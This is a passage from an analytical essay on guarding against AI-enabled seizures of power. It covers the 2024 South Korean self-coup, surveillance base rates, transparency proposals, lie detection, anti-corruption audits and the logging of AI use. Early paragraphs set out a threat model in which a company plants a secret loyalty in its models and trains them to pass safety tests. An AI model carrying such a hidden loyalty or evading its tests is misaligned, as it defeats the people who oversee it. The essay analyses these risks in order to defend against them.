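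Such plotters need secrecy until the day of the coup and publicity after that. If someone reveals the plan a week early, the other soldiers learn that the outcome is still open, and the government can say so on the radio first. The preparations are also fairly distinctive. Captains can explain a night-time troop movement as an exercise, but they would struggle to explain a list of ministers to arrest. The captains' superiors have a strong motive to act on a warning because they would lose their positions in the coup. The argument for surveillance is strongest here, but it supports only counterintelligence within the armed forces, which most countries already have. It would weaken if the officers could take over military robots, which they wouldn't have to persuade. Davidson thinks secret control of 10% of an army's machines could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

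A chief executive who plans to use secretly loyal AI needs secrecy for much longer. Davidson told AXRP that a new testing method might reveal the loyalty five years after training, so the company would have to keep testers away from the model and destroy the training records. There would be plenty of evidence, but most of it would look like ordinary work because every AI company trains its models to behave in particular ways. The people who added the loyalty could also read the code for the company's safety tests and train the model to pass them.

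Phone taps would be of little use against this executive, and the company's security staff work for him. A government agency would be more independent, but it would need the legal power to demand access to a model and experts who can examine it. Deterrence could work well, because a single discovery would end the scheme. Davidson thinks that, for most of the period of rapid AI progress, a company considering a secret loyalty might conclude that it would probably get caught.

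The claim about secrecy fits worst when a leader removes the checks on power one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A leader of this kind fills the courts and legislature with supporters and passes laws that strengthen the presidency. Each step is public. Opponents call the steps an attack on democracy and supporters call them reform, a disagreement that surveillance cannot settle. By the time the pattern is beyond dispute, the leader may have appointed the people who run the surveillance.

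Forethought expects better public information to help a lot against gradual erosion but not at all against a sudden takeover with advanced weapons. This is hard to reconcile with its claim about secrecy, because gradual erosion depends on secrecy less than other kinds of takeover do. Exposure can still matter in gradual erosion if it reveals an aim. For example, voters who tolerate a court reform might turn against it if they heard a recording of the president explaining that its purpose is to cancel the next election.

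The evidence supports the narrower claim that people who seize power must ensure that those who could stop them do not recognise the seizure, or know that others recognise it too, until resistance is hopeless. This does not always require them to hide their actions.

### South Korea, December 2024

A self-coup occurs when a head of government overthrows the checks on his own office. On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on late-night television. Manila Bulletin's *South Korea's ousted President Yoon plotted martial law to eliminate rivals* (2025) reports that hundreds of troops surrounded parliament and entered the election commission's offices. Thousands of people gathered to protest. Lawmakers got past the soldiers and police and voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

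A special counsel concluded that preparations for martial law began by October 2023 at the latest, more than a year before the declaration, as the journalist Yoon Min-sik (2025) reported in *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*. The investigators found no genuine emergency behind the declaration. In *Testing Democratic Resilience*, the law professor Yoomin Won (2025) reads their findings as proof of a calculated attempt at authoritarian control.

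Much of the planning happened over dinner. In early August 2024, the president hosted two men at his residence, Kim Yong-hyun, who was defence minister by the time of the declaration, and Yeo In-hyung, who led the Defense Counterintelligence Command. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the president complained about certain politicians and trade unionists, said the legal system offered no way to deal with them, and called for emergency measures. Kim began formal preparations after another meeting at the residence on November 24. The president had also sent drones into North Korea. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that an appeals court found he did this to provoke a response that would justify martial law, and that it reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 on December 4, 2026.

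A microphone at the August dinner would have recorded damning evidence. But people outside the room would have seen only a president dining with his security chiefs and sending drones over a hostile neighbour. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons that North Korea had sent south. A defence lawyer quoted in The Korea Times (2024) also defended the declaration of martial law itself, arguing that the constitution gives the president sole authority to make it.

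The courts have rejected most of this. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, partly because the president had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate and had falsified the official proclamation to hide this. Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) adds that he called eleven cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and that several testified he only told them his decision. A district court had already sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that he still argues declaring martial law is not itself an insurrection, and that an appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027. If judges need more than two years to decide whether a televised act was a crime, software could hardly have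 classified the preparations for it reliably in advance.

The opposition lawmaker Kim Min-seok warned in August 2024 that martial law was coming, but most people dismissed this as partisan banter, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. On October 25 he told reporters that the president was deliberately provoking a crisis with North Korea and might declare martial law, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Min-seok* reports. A recording might have persuaded people who distrusted the opposition, but a leak could have hurried the plotters. The Korea Times' *Former defense minister warned of leaks before martial law declaration, reports say* (2024) reports that the defence minister told people around him that information seemed to be getting out, and suggests that the declaration may have come early as a result. If so, the fear of exposure did not prevent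 the attempt, although the haste may have helped it fail.

South Korea's experience most undermines the premise that the watchers would be independent. The Defense Counterintelligence Command had wide powers to gather intelligence on military personnel, so it was the obvious body to notice a plot involving the army, but its commander, Yeo, was in the plot. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the command sent personnel to the election commission on the president's orders and supported plans to detain politicians. With better surveillance tools, Yeo would have known more about the officers and politicians who might resist.

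Some of his subordinates resisted. When Yeo ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director, Colonel Yoon Bi-na, objected that a search requires a specific criminal allegation. All six of her colleagues in the legal office joined her. ICONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes their objection and how another legal officer helped keep an army corps from deploying. Forethought thinks refusals by military commanders probably prevented something much worse.

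The self-coup therefore failed without any help from surveillance. This is limited evidence against surveillance, because the failure depended on soldiers and lawyers who could refuse, and an automated army might have none. South Korea disbanded its Defence Counterintelligence Command in August 2026 and divided its main functions among separate bodies, according to The Korea Times' *Defense ministry launches new counterintelligence headquarters* (2026). Asia News Network's *South Korea's Defence Counterintelligence Command to disband after 49 years* describes a plan to limit background checks on generals to basic data, with the ministry's inspector general supervising. A future president would find it harder to misuse such an agency, but the agency would also know less about generals planning their own coup.

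### Finding five plotters

Even if the watchers are honest, plotters are so rare that a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would still flag mostly innocent people. Nobody has a detector this accurate, and mature democracies have had too few coup plots to build one from.

Now suppose there are five plotters among 10,000 senior officials, officers and executives. The detector will probably flag all five, along with about 10 innocent people, so one flagged person in three is a plotter. If the authorities screen a population of 250 million for the same five people, they get about 250,000 false alarms, and only one flagged person in roughly 50,000 is a plotter. At one week per inquiry, one investigator could look into everyone flagged in the smaller group in 15 weeks. Doing the same for the whole population would take about 5,000 investigators a year.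 To be as accurate for the whole population as for the smaller group, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 25 million.

Bostrom mentions that a frightened state might go as far as detaining anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. In the example, a flagged member of the public has about a 0.002% chance of being a plotter, far below even that threshold.

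The figures for officials look much better only because the example assumes that a plot exists. If there is a plot in one year out of fifty, and the authorities screen the same number of officials every year, they would get about 500 false alarms and find five plotters over the fifty years. That is a hundred innocent people for every plotter, the ratio that Bostrom expects a terrified public to accept after the loss of several cities. If the authorities screened the whole population, the ratio would be 2.5 million to one. But a false alarm doesn't have to lead to prison. If it leads only to an auditor's questions, ten a year among the most powerful people in a country seems tolerable.

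The basic calculation also leaves out that one captured conspirator can expose the others. If the detector flagged half of all plotters, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of the five about 97% of the time. The authorities could therefore use a stricter threshold, which would miss more individual plotters but raise fewer false alarms. They would lose this advantage against a lone executive with an AI workforce, whom the same detector would miss half the time.

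Screening only senior people would miss the captains and majors in a junior officers' plot, but ordinary military counterintelligence could cover them. Neither group justifies screening the other 249 million or so people, few of whom are in a position to seize power.

### What could work without watching everyone

The remaining premise is that nothing less intrusive than surveillance would be enough. One alternative is to give more people access to advanced AI, so that no group gets far ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse would keep the strongest systems available to many parties and spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Davidson said on AXRP that having even two separate developers would help a great deal. Each could test the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's system control a robot while the other company's system could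 shut it down.

Wider access is a serious risk because it would also help the attackers whom Bostrom fears. A system that helps a parliament find a hidden loyalty might help someone else design a pathogen. A reasonable compromise is to give the strongest systems to institutions that have a duty to resist a coup. Forethought wants legislatures and courts to use much more AI and to have experts who understand it. But access to AI doesn't bring access to weapons. Davidson points out that nobody outside the government could install a rival system on the government's robots.

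AI that follows the law would address this problem directly. Forethought describes proposals to train government AI systems to obey the law as well as their instructions, and a more modest requirement that they refuse to help undermine the constitutional order. Such a system would do what Colonel Yoon Bi-na did. It might not have been able to decide in a single evening whether the president could lawfully declare martial law, but it could have refused to keep lawmakers out of parliament without settling that question, because the constitution gives parliament the power to end martial law.

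The law is often less clear than this. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, joked that he is only 90% sure the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy. He also noted that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, and asked whether machines that always enforced the law would prevent changes that later generations would welcome. Davidson suggested that an AI system could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its justices acted in good faith, but admitted that he had no complete answer. He also acknowledged that a country that automates its army decides in advance, perhaps without noticing, which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis.

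Law-following AI also depends on the people who train it. A secret loyalty trained into the AI would defeat it, and a president who wants obedient drones will oppose it. Forethought suggests that legislatures could also require several people to authorise certain uses of autonomous weapons, limit how much force any one person can command, and require technical barriers against using the weapons on domestic opponents. It says the US Congress could add such rules to the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year. It accepts that the rules could slow the adoption of AI, and that a democracy has to survive foreign competition as well as coups.

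Privacy tools are an alternative that takes the opposite approach to surveillance. Secure communication makes it harder for a government to find and arrest the people organising against it, though Forethought concedes that it can also shield collusion among plotters. Privacy tools probably help the opposition more. South Korea's president could already speak privately at his own dinner table, while protesters and opposition politicians have no guarded residence and have to rely on their phones.

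Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a broader programme called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, including vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and better ways to judge information online. This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin especially favours defences that don't rely on a central authority to decide who is dangerous. Secure software would make an army's robots harder to hack, and protection against disease would weaken the original case for monitoring everyone. The programme would do much less to stop a president who already has lawful command of the robots.

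These measures make universal surveillance hard to justify as a defence against coups, since they act on the weapons and AI systems that a plotter would need. Some monitoring would still be needed, because a government could falsely claim that its drones refuse unlawful orders, or a company that its models have no hidden loyalties. To check such claims, outsiders would need access to the systems and some way to question the people in charge of them.

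## Making the powerful visible: mutual transparency, lie detection and audits

Outsiders who want to question the people in charge usually depend on those people for information. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has argued since the 1990s that the remedy is to let everyone watch everyone, including the police and politicians. Others propose watching the powerful far more closely than anyone else.

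### Two cities with the same cameras

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, Brin imagines two near-future cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first city only the police receive the pictures, while in the second any citizen can use a wristwatch to view the pictures from any camera. A woman out late in the second city checks that nobody is waiting round the corner, and an officer arrests a shoplifter strictly by the rules because she knows that strangers may be watching. This city bans cameras from some indoor places but not from police headquarters, where citizens can look into the camera control room.

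Brin thinks that people will have to choose between these cities, because cameras will keep getting smaller and cheaper regardless of the law. In his view, privacy laws restrain ordinary people while the rich, the police and the technically skilled keep watching in secret. In *On Surveillance and Privacy*, Brin (2010) adds that he had spent a decade asking champions of privacy to name one period in history when restricting information kept elites uninformed for long, and that nobody had. This is a very demanding test. A law against secret recording can be worth having even if some officials break it, because it gives their victims a case in court.

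Brin's story of the cities rests on his view that criticism is the only cure people have ever found for large mistakes. He thinks leaders hate criticism and will avoid it unless others can see what they do and make them answer for it. He calls this reciprocal accountability, and he doesn't think a constitution can supply it alone. Many Latin American countries copied the checks and balances of the United States in the nineteenth century, and by his account none stayed consistently free. He credits the difference to a popular habit of suspecting authority in the United States. In a review for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling wrote that Brin expects liberty to flourish when the state is accountable and does not call for a weak state.

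Brin also denies that openness would end privacy. Diners in a crowded restaurant rarely stare at one another, partly because they might be caught. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, people could peep through holes without that fear. Being able to see who is looking protects diners, who are roughly equals. But people filmed by a street camera can't see who is watching from home, so Brin's second city would need a public record of who watched whom.

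### Cameras pointed upwards

The engineer Steve Mann named the practice of watching the watchers "sousveillance". *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) proposes giving individuals the same tools that organisations use on them. Its best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. In 2001 Mann and his students staged five performances in the shops, restaurants and streets of a large Canadian city, wearing computers with cameras in places where the management also had cameras, to see how hard staff would try to stop them. Guards and clerks often responded to the visible cameras with performances of their own.

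However, guards and clerks don't set a company's surveillance policy. A person with a camera can record only the officials they meet, so sousveillance works well as a check on a violent police officer but poorly on an executive who types instructions to an AI system in a private office.

Stuart Armstrong's essay *Life in the fishbowl* (2013), excerpted in Gizmodo, considers the possible benefits of recording everybody all the time. Armstrong points out that many abuses go unreported because the abuser has power over the victim. With a recording, an employee whose manager demanded illegal unpaid overtime could move to another job and then complain with proof. Armstrong also expects petty bribery to vanish and police brutality to decline. He thinks the police could give up many of their powers to stop, search and question people on suspicion, because the recordings would usually show who was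 guilty.

His blog post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, *Enlightened surveillance?*, is more directly relevant to plots. It suggests that if powerful people tried to exempt themselves, the gaps in the record would be conspicuous, and software could infer much of what had happened from the surrounding data. But presidents and generals have lawful secrets, so a gap in the record of a presidential residence would prove very little. For example, a gap during the South Korean president's dinners with his security chiefs would have looked routine.

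Armstrong writes in the essay that he would never argue that the benefits of total surveillance outweigh the harms. He is still sometimes taken for an advocate of it, and he replied to one critic under the post that he had "at no point" advocated it. He expects total surveillance to arrive gradually, as people accept cameras for convenience or protection, and wants the public to know in advance which benefits to demand.

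Another reader objected that villagers have always watched one another, and that they use what they see to punish unusual beliefs and keep the weak in their place. On this view, visibility gives more power to those who already have it. Armstrong answered that villagers share one set of values and care what their neighbours do, while people in cities mostly don't, so we can't predict from villages how a large and varied society would behave. He may be right about neighbours, but a ruling party that does care what people believe could make a large city much more like a village.

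### Watching people in proportion to their power

In Brin's second city, a police chief and a shop assistant face the same scrutiny. Another approach is to scrutinize people more the more power they have. Many countries already do this a little by requiring ministers to declare their income and shareholdings.

*What If We Could Monitor Human Intent?*, a forum post, takes the idea about as far as it can go. *What If We Could Monitor Human Intent?* imagines that in a century or two everyone wears or carries an implant that reads brain signals and summarises the wearer's intentions. The scrutiny comes in three levels:

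1. Politicians, chief executives, judges and military commanders undergo continuous, detailed scanning, and the public can see some of the results while they are in office.
2. Local leaders, business owners and people with a large following have periodic checks.
3. For everyone else the device stays passive unless it detects an intention to commit violence, abuse or large-scale fraud.

Warnings go into a permanent record that no government can alter, and an AI system decides which to pass to the authorities. The post is a thought experiment, and its author acknowledges that the software might mistake a daydream or a dark joke for a plan, and that whoever set the thresholds could define dissent as dangerous.

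Even the lightest level of monitoring puts a device on every head. A software setting then determines how closely a shopkeeper or a president is monitored, and a new government could change it overnight. A system that monitors powerful people more closely is much safer if the equipment exists only around the people it is meant to watch, as with recorders in ministers' offices or inspectors inside AI companies.

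Grading also requires someone to decide who counts as powerful. Brin suspects, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, that elites would write the definition and then exploit every exception. Lawmakers can partly avoid this by attaching the duty to an office, such as defence minister, so that nobody has to judge whether the person holding it is dangerous. This approach would still miss people who have influence without a post, such as a president's brother or a rich donor.

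### Does seeing give citizens any power?

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) challenges the basic premise of Brin's proposal. He gives the example of a police officer who demands your identification. The officer can use your name to search databases, open a file on you or add you to a watch list. If you ask for the officer's name in return, you can do almost nothing with it.

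Schneier loosely compares existing power to an exponent applied to new information. Suppose a citizen's exponent is 1 and a police force's is 3. If both sides get twice as much information, the gap between them widens, because the citizen's power doubles while that of the police grows eightfold (2³ = 8).

In reply, Brin accepts that elites exploit such differences but says that secrecy helps them even more. His remedy is to set them against each other, regulators against tycoons and lawyers against corporations. Citizens can also pool their influence in campaigning organisations, which raises their joint exponent. The Rodney King case supports him, since Holliday's video mattered because a separate authority was able and willing to use it. A state jury failed to convict the officers in the video, but federal prosecutors brought a second case, and a jury convicted two of them in 1993.

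That reply weakens as power becomes more concentrated. Commenters on a forum post that borrows Brin's title, *The Transparent Society*, asked how much it would help the people of Hong Kong to watch the police when the police have all the guns. They also doubted that citizens with the same raw data as a large organisation could analyse it equally well. Cheap AI would help with the analysis if the public's systems were not far behind those of the people being watched, but it would not reduce the police's advantage in weapons. If a ruler already commanded a loyal robot army, a live broadcast from his office would show his subjects what he planned but would not help them stop him. Transparency therefore has to work before the takeover, while courts, legislatures and soldiers can still refuse to cooperate.

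Full mutual transparency would also remove some secrets that protect citizens from the powerful. In the discussion under the *Transparent Society* post, Vitalik Buterin argues that when voters can prove how they voted, someone can pay or punish them for it. Democracies use secret ballots for this reason, so a society with no secrets would lose one of its main checks on rulers.

Schneier and Brin differ less than their titles suggest. Schneier wants cameras on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, because openness in government narrows the power gap, while openness forced on ordinary people widens it. He cites the case of Erik Crespo, a seventeen-year-old suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective had denied under oath that the interrogation took place. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead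 of fifteen and charged the detective with perjury. Brin read Schneier's argument as an endorsement of his own view. They still disagree about whether ordinary citizens must accept the same exposure. Schneier's one-way transparency is enough for guarding against a seizure of power.

### Why the powerful would be last

One commenter on the *Transparent Society* post predicted that any such scheme would stop "exactly halfway", making ordinary lives transparent while the people at the top kept their privacy on national security grounds. Readers of *What If We Could Monitor Human Intent?* expected the same of brain scanners. They thought employers would require scans for a job, churches would scan their members, and nobody would scan the rulers. Another reader pointed out that employers could already demand their staff's social media passwords and mostly don't. But the author agreed that one-sided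 scanning was likely without deliberate safeguards, since authorities have usually tried out surveillance on the powerless first.

Brin's claim that elites have never let anyone blind them weakens his own case, because it is hard to see why such elites would let everyone watch them. His best answer is that they sometimes have. American politicians grudgingly passed the Freedom of Information Act and laws that open official meetings to the public. In his reply to Schneier, Brin reported that police officers regularly arrested people for filming them, and that judges threw out the arrests every time. "Every time" is surely too strong, but the right to film the police did survive.

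The transparency post's author replied that he had not proposed a half-finished scheme, and that society should undo the scheme completely if it stalled. But by then the people who benefited from the half-finished version would control the means of undoing it. Another commenter made the better suggestion that supporters of transparency should work on watching the powerful first, because surveillance of the public is already far ahead. If the scheme then stopped halfway, a few thousand officials and executives would be closely watched, which is all that protection against a coup requires.

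### Weapons designs in a world without secrets

If no organisation could keep a secret, plots would become known, but so would designs for nuclear warheads, methods of making pathogens and the weights of the most capable AI models.

The post on transparency nevertheless claims that openness would protect against Bostrom's "easy nukes". If someone discovered a way to make a deadly virus with common equipment, biotechnology workers could watch one another without waiting for a government to recognise the danger. They might notice that a colleague had kept a copy of the method, seemed unusually moody or had gone to the laboratory at three in the morning.

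A defender of openness can add that ignorance seldom stops people from building such weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and others hold back largely because the existing nuclear powers threaten them and because enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide. Most biological weapons have needed industrial-scale production, which neighbours and inspectors could see more easily in an open world.

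This is reasonable for weapons that need a factory. It fails for the easily made weapons that worry Bostrom, because an attacker could read the recipe and use it before anyone reviewed the recordings. AI weights are even harder to contain, since using them takes no factory, only enough computers to run them.

Openness could also leave a country exposed in war. The post compares such a country to a chess player who sees only some of the opponent's pieces while the opponent sees the whole board. The author hopes that a society with so much trust would be rich enough to field more pieces, but he doesn't know and recommends war games to find out.

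The obvious compromise is to reveal how powerful people behave and make decisions but keep dangerous technical details secret. Brin himself says openness is not always better than secrecy. However, plotters could use any exemption for dangerous knowledge to conceal their plans. Independent inspectors with security clearance could examine a secret project without publishing its methods, but the public would have to trust them.

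### Lie detection for leaders

A reliable lie detector would reveal things that cameras miss. A legislature could use one when asking a chief executive under oath whether he had ever ordered an AI model to be loyal to him. He could answer yes or no without revealing any weapons design.

The detector would have to work on people who are practised at public speaking, have months to prepare and stand to gain control of a country. Developers can't easily test it on such people. It would also work better for questions about facts than for questions about motives. South Korea's president may well have believed that he was saving the constitution when he declared martial law, so he might have passed a test of sincerity. "Have you discussed martial law with the defence minister?" is a safer question than "Do you intend to overthrow democracy?" Because plans change, someone would have to repeat the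 questions regularly, and there would have to be a penalty for refusing to answer.

Leaders would have their own reasons to distrust a lie detector. If it were an AI system, its supplier might be a company whose chief executive it was supposed to examine. A detector with a secret loyalty would clear the guilty and incriminate their rivals, so each side would want to inspect it and test it on known lies.

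Existing lie detection methods are far from reliable. The US National Research Council's 2003 review of the polygraph, which measures signs of stress such as pulse and sweating, gave the example of ten spies among 10,000 employees. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. A setting that failed only about 40 people would let eight of the spies pass. Machine learning has outperformed human judgement in easier conditions. In a 2024 experiment by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, a language model trained on true and false written statements about people's weekend plans classified about two-thirds correctly, while people did no better than chance. Detecting lies in a minister's prepared statement about a coup would be much harder.

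In the same experiment, most people did not ask for the lie detector's result, but those who did usually followed it when it flagged someone as lying. Inaccurate detectors could therefore still do a lot of harm, especially if an incumbent used them to test subordinates' loyalty.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists lie detection among the technologies that could help a regime stay in power. A ruler could ask every officer whether he would obey an order to clear parliament. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 officers would refuse, and a detector classifies two-thirds of each group correctly. If the ruler dismisses everyone it flags, he removes about 133 officers who would refuse and 267 who would obey. Among the 600 who remain, the share who would refuse falls from 20% to 11%. A second test with independent errors would lower it to about 6%.

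A court could not convict anyone on such evidence, but a ruler can use it to decide whom to dismiss, because he can replace anyone he dismisses by mistake. The detector would therefore help him staff a plot, even though it is nearly useless for catching plotters. The South Korean legal officers who objected to illegal orders in December 2024 are the kind of people a ruler would have used it to remove beforehand.

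More accurate lie detection would only partly change this balance. A near-perfect detector would let a parliament clear or expose a president, but it would also let a president find every disloyal general, so the outcome would depend on who could compel whom to take the test. A law could reserve testing for holders of the highest offices, let only courts or legislatures order it, and forbid asking subordinates about their political loyalty. The law would need to be in force before the technology worked well, because an incumbent who had already screened his officials for loyalty could ignore it.

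### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

Audits are a much older way to check on officials, and economists have measured their effects in randomised studies. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its whole annual budget. After the money was awarded but before work began, Olken told a random selection of these villages that government auditors would certainly come, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

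To measure theft, engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, surveyed local prices and asked villagers what they had earned, then compared the estimated cost with the accounts. They had also built test roads to learn how much material disappears during honest construction. Across all the villages, about 24% of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, to just under 20%.

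Most of the theft continued even though an inspection was guaranteed. Olken found that the auditors mainly uncovered procedural faults, which would seldom support a prosecution. Officials in the audited villages also gave more project jobs to their own relatives, which suggests that some switched to favouritism that the auditors were less likely to challenge.

The study also tested something close to Brin's idea. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in some of these villages it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers talked more openly about corruption, but the total amount of missing money did not fall measurably. Villagers curbed the theft of wages, which they would have lost personally, but did much less about missing gravel, where each of them could leave the work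 to someone else. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders otherwise steered the forms towards their supporters.

This is some of the best evidence against relying on citizens alone. Everyone in the village had a right to attend and could see the road, but few people had enough at stake to check the materials. A plot to seize a country would threaten each citizen far more than missing gravel does, but evidence about an AI model's training is far harder for a layperson to judge, and people would still be tempted to leave the work to others.

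In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery, and some were picked more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities on their first audit with others that had already had one, and found about 8% less corruption in the second group. This is a relative fall, so it is much smaller than the fall of eight percentage points in Indonesia, which amounted to nearly a third of the missing money. Unlike the Indonesian figure, the Brazilian one measures the lasting effect of an audit that was already over.

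The programme had protections against corrupt inspectors. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors, hired by competitive examination and well paid, spent one or two weeks in each place, and headquarters published their reports online. By February 2015 the teams had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. When a neighbouring municipality was audited, corruption also fell by 7.5% in places with local media, where the mayor was more likely to hear about the audit.

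Avis and colleagues then asked why mayors had changed their behaviour. An audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20%. Using a model, they attribute 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal penalties and other consequences outside elections. They found less evidence that voters had removed corrupt mayors or that fear of losing elections had made mayors more honest. This breakdown depends on the model's assumptions, but it fits the Indonesian result. In both countries, officials responded to an outside authority that could punish them, and public exposure had less effect without one.

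### Cameras on police officers

Police body cameras come closest to the sousveillance that Schneier and Brin both favour, and the results have disappointed many supporters. In Washington, DC, David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned cameras among 2,224 officers and tracked the officers for at least seven months. Those with cameras used force and drew complaints about as often as those without, with no statistically significant difference in either.

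A wider review, *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, covers 30 studies. In the 22 that counted complaints, officers with cameras received 16.6% fewer. The result was barely statistically significant, and the reviewers could not tell whether officers had behaved better or citizens had become less inclined to complain. Effects on the use of force varied widely across studies.

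Officers with and without cameras often work together in Washington, which may have hidden part of the cameras' effect. Who controls the recording probably also matters. In many departments the officer has to switch the camera on and the department keeps the footage, so the people being watched hold much of the evidence. Holliday and Crespo made recordings that the police did not control. A president who kept the only copy of the recordings from his own office would have the same kind of control over the evidence as these departments.

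### China's "Zero Trust"

The nearest thing to large-scale AI surveillance of officials is China's Zero Trust system, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies developed. *Chinese Officials Are Shutting Down AI For Corrupt Detection* (Harin, 2019) dates its use to 2012. According to a Dailymotion summary of South China Morning Post reporting, the system could cross-check more than 150 protected government databases. It looked for suspicious property transfers, land purchases, construction deals and demolitions, and for unusual growth in officials' savings.

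Chen's newspaper report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, states that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials although it ran in only 30 counties and cities, roughly 1% of the country's total. Officials resisted it, and many local governments had switched it off by early 2019. Futurism's *Did it work too well?* quotes a researcher on the project as saying that the system was usually right but poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, so people had to work closely with it and make the final decision.

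The count of 8,721 has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of these officials ordinary investigators would have caught anyway. The resistance is more informative, because the officials Zero Trust monitored had the power to get rid of it and used that power. Their objections weren't necessarily corrupt, since an honest official might also dislike an accusation that nobody can explain.

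The central government did not give up on the method. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes new guidelines issued after President Xi Jinping called in January 2025 for a stronger fight against corruption. That month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, a state property administrator, after AI flagged several public tenders. Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees that judged their bids. A local investigator said there were too many tenders for people to examine them all. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) reports that the alerts led to several verified cases.

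These systems are part of a campaign in which China disciplined 983,000 people in 2025, including 69 senior officials (The Nation Thailand, *China punishes 69 senior officials in 2025 graft crackdown*, 2026). Xiong, in *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, argues that Zhejiang's system uses AI to restrain power because it watches office-holders and leaves ordinary citizens alone. Xiong is right about whom it watches, but the party's discipline commission answers to the party leadership, so the system restrains everyone in government except the top leaders and gives those leaders more information about everyone else. Local officials managed to switch off Zero Trust, but the leadership still got the AI monitoring it wanted.

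### From mayors to heads of state

In every successful programme, the people being watched answered to a stronger authority. Indonesia's central government could audit a village, Brazil's could prosecute a mayor, and China's could detain a provincial administrator. A president who controls the police and the auditors answers to no such authority. Brazil's audit lottery even excluded cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, where the most powerful mayors govern.

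Theft is also easier to control through audits than attempts to seize power are. Auditors see thousands of road projects and tenders, so they learn what a false invoice looks like, and a programme that stops only a third of thefts still saves a third of the money. Stopping a third of coup attempts would be valuable too, but if just one of the others succeeded, the new ruler could abolish the programme along with the other checks on power. Officials under audit also switched to methods that attracted less scrutiny, and a would-be ruler with capable AI advisers would probably do this better than a village road committee.

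For these reasons the field studies are weak evidence about whether audits could stop a head of government. They are more relevant to the chief executives of AI companies, who for now are in roughly the position of a Brazilian mayor. They run powerful organisations, but a government can send inspectors, demand records and prosecute them. The studies suggest that inspections should be certain or random, that well-paid teams from outside the company should carry them out, and that any wrongdoing they find should lead to legal penalties as well as bad publicity. Such inspections would work only while the government remained stronger than the company and was not conspiring with it.

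Inspectors auditing a head of government would have to answer to institutions that leader doesn't control, such as a legislature with its own investigators or a court that can order the release of records. Audits cannot create that independence, but where it exists, they can show a parliament that a president has bypassed the usual approval for military AI in time for its members to refuse funding.

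## Recording how AI companies and governments use AI

A parliament can question a president about military AI only if it can find out what the president has asked the systems to do. Several proposals would therefore have AI companies and government agencies log their use of advanced AI and let outsiders check the logs. A typical entry would include the instruction, the account it came from, the system's answer and the computing power used. Such logging is far less intrusive than watching everyone, because it covers only people's use of one kind of tool, mostly at work.

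### Rules that a reviewer can apply

People who review logs need rules that distinguish abuse from ordinary work. Davidson and colleagues propose writing these rules into model specifications, which set out how a developer's models should behave, and into contracts between AI companies and governments. One possible rule would forbid using government AI for a party's benefit. Another would require AI systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or insert a secret loyalty. Secret loyalties need their own rule because inserting one may not break any existing law.

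A model that follows these rules will refuse some requests, but many steps towards a coup look harmless on their own. Lobbying is legal, and a search for weaknesses in military drones may come from an engineer who wants to fix them. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose that developers review patterns of use across many sessions, along with information about each user's job. The drone search would be routine for a security engineer but alarming for a chief executive's political adviser.

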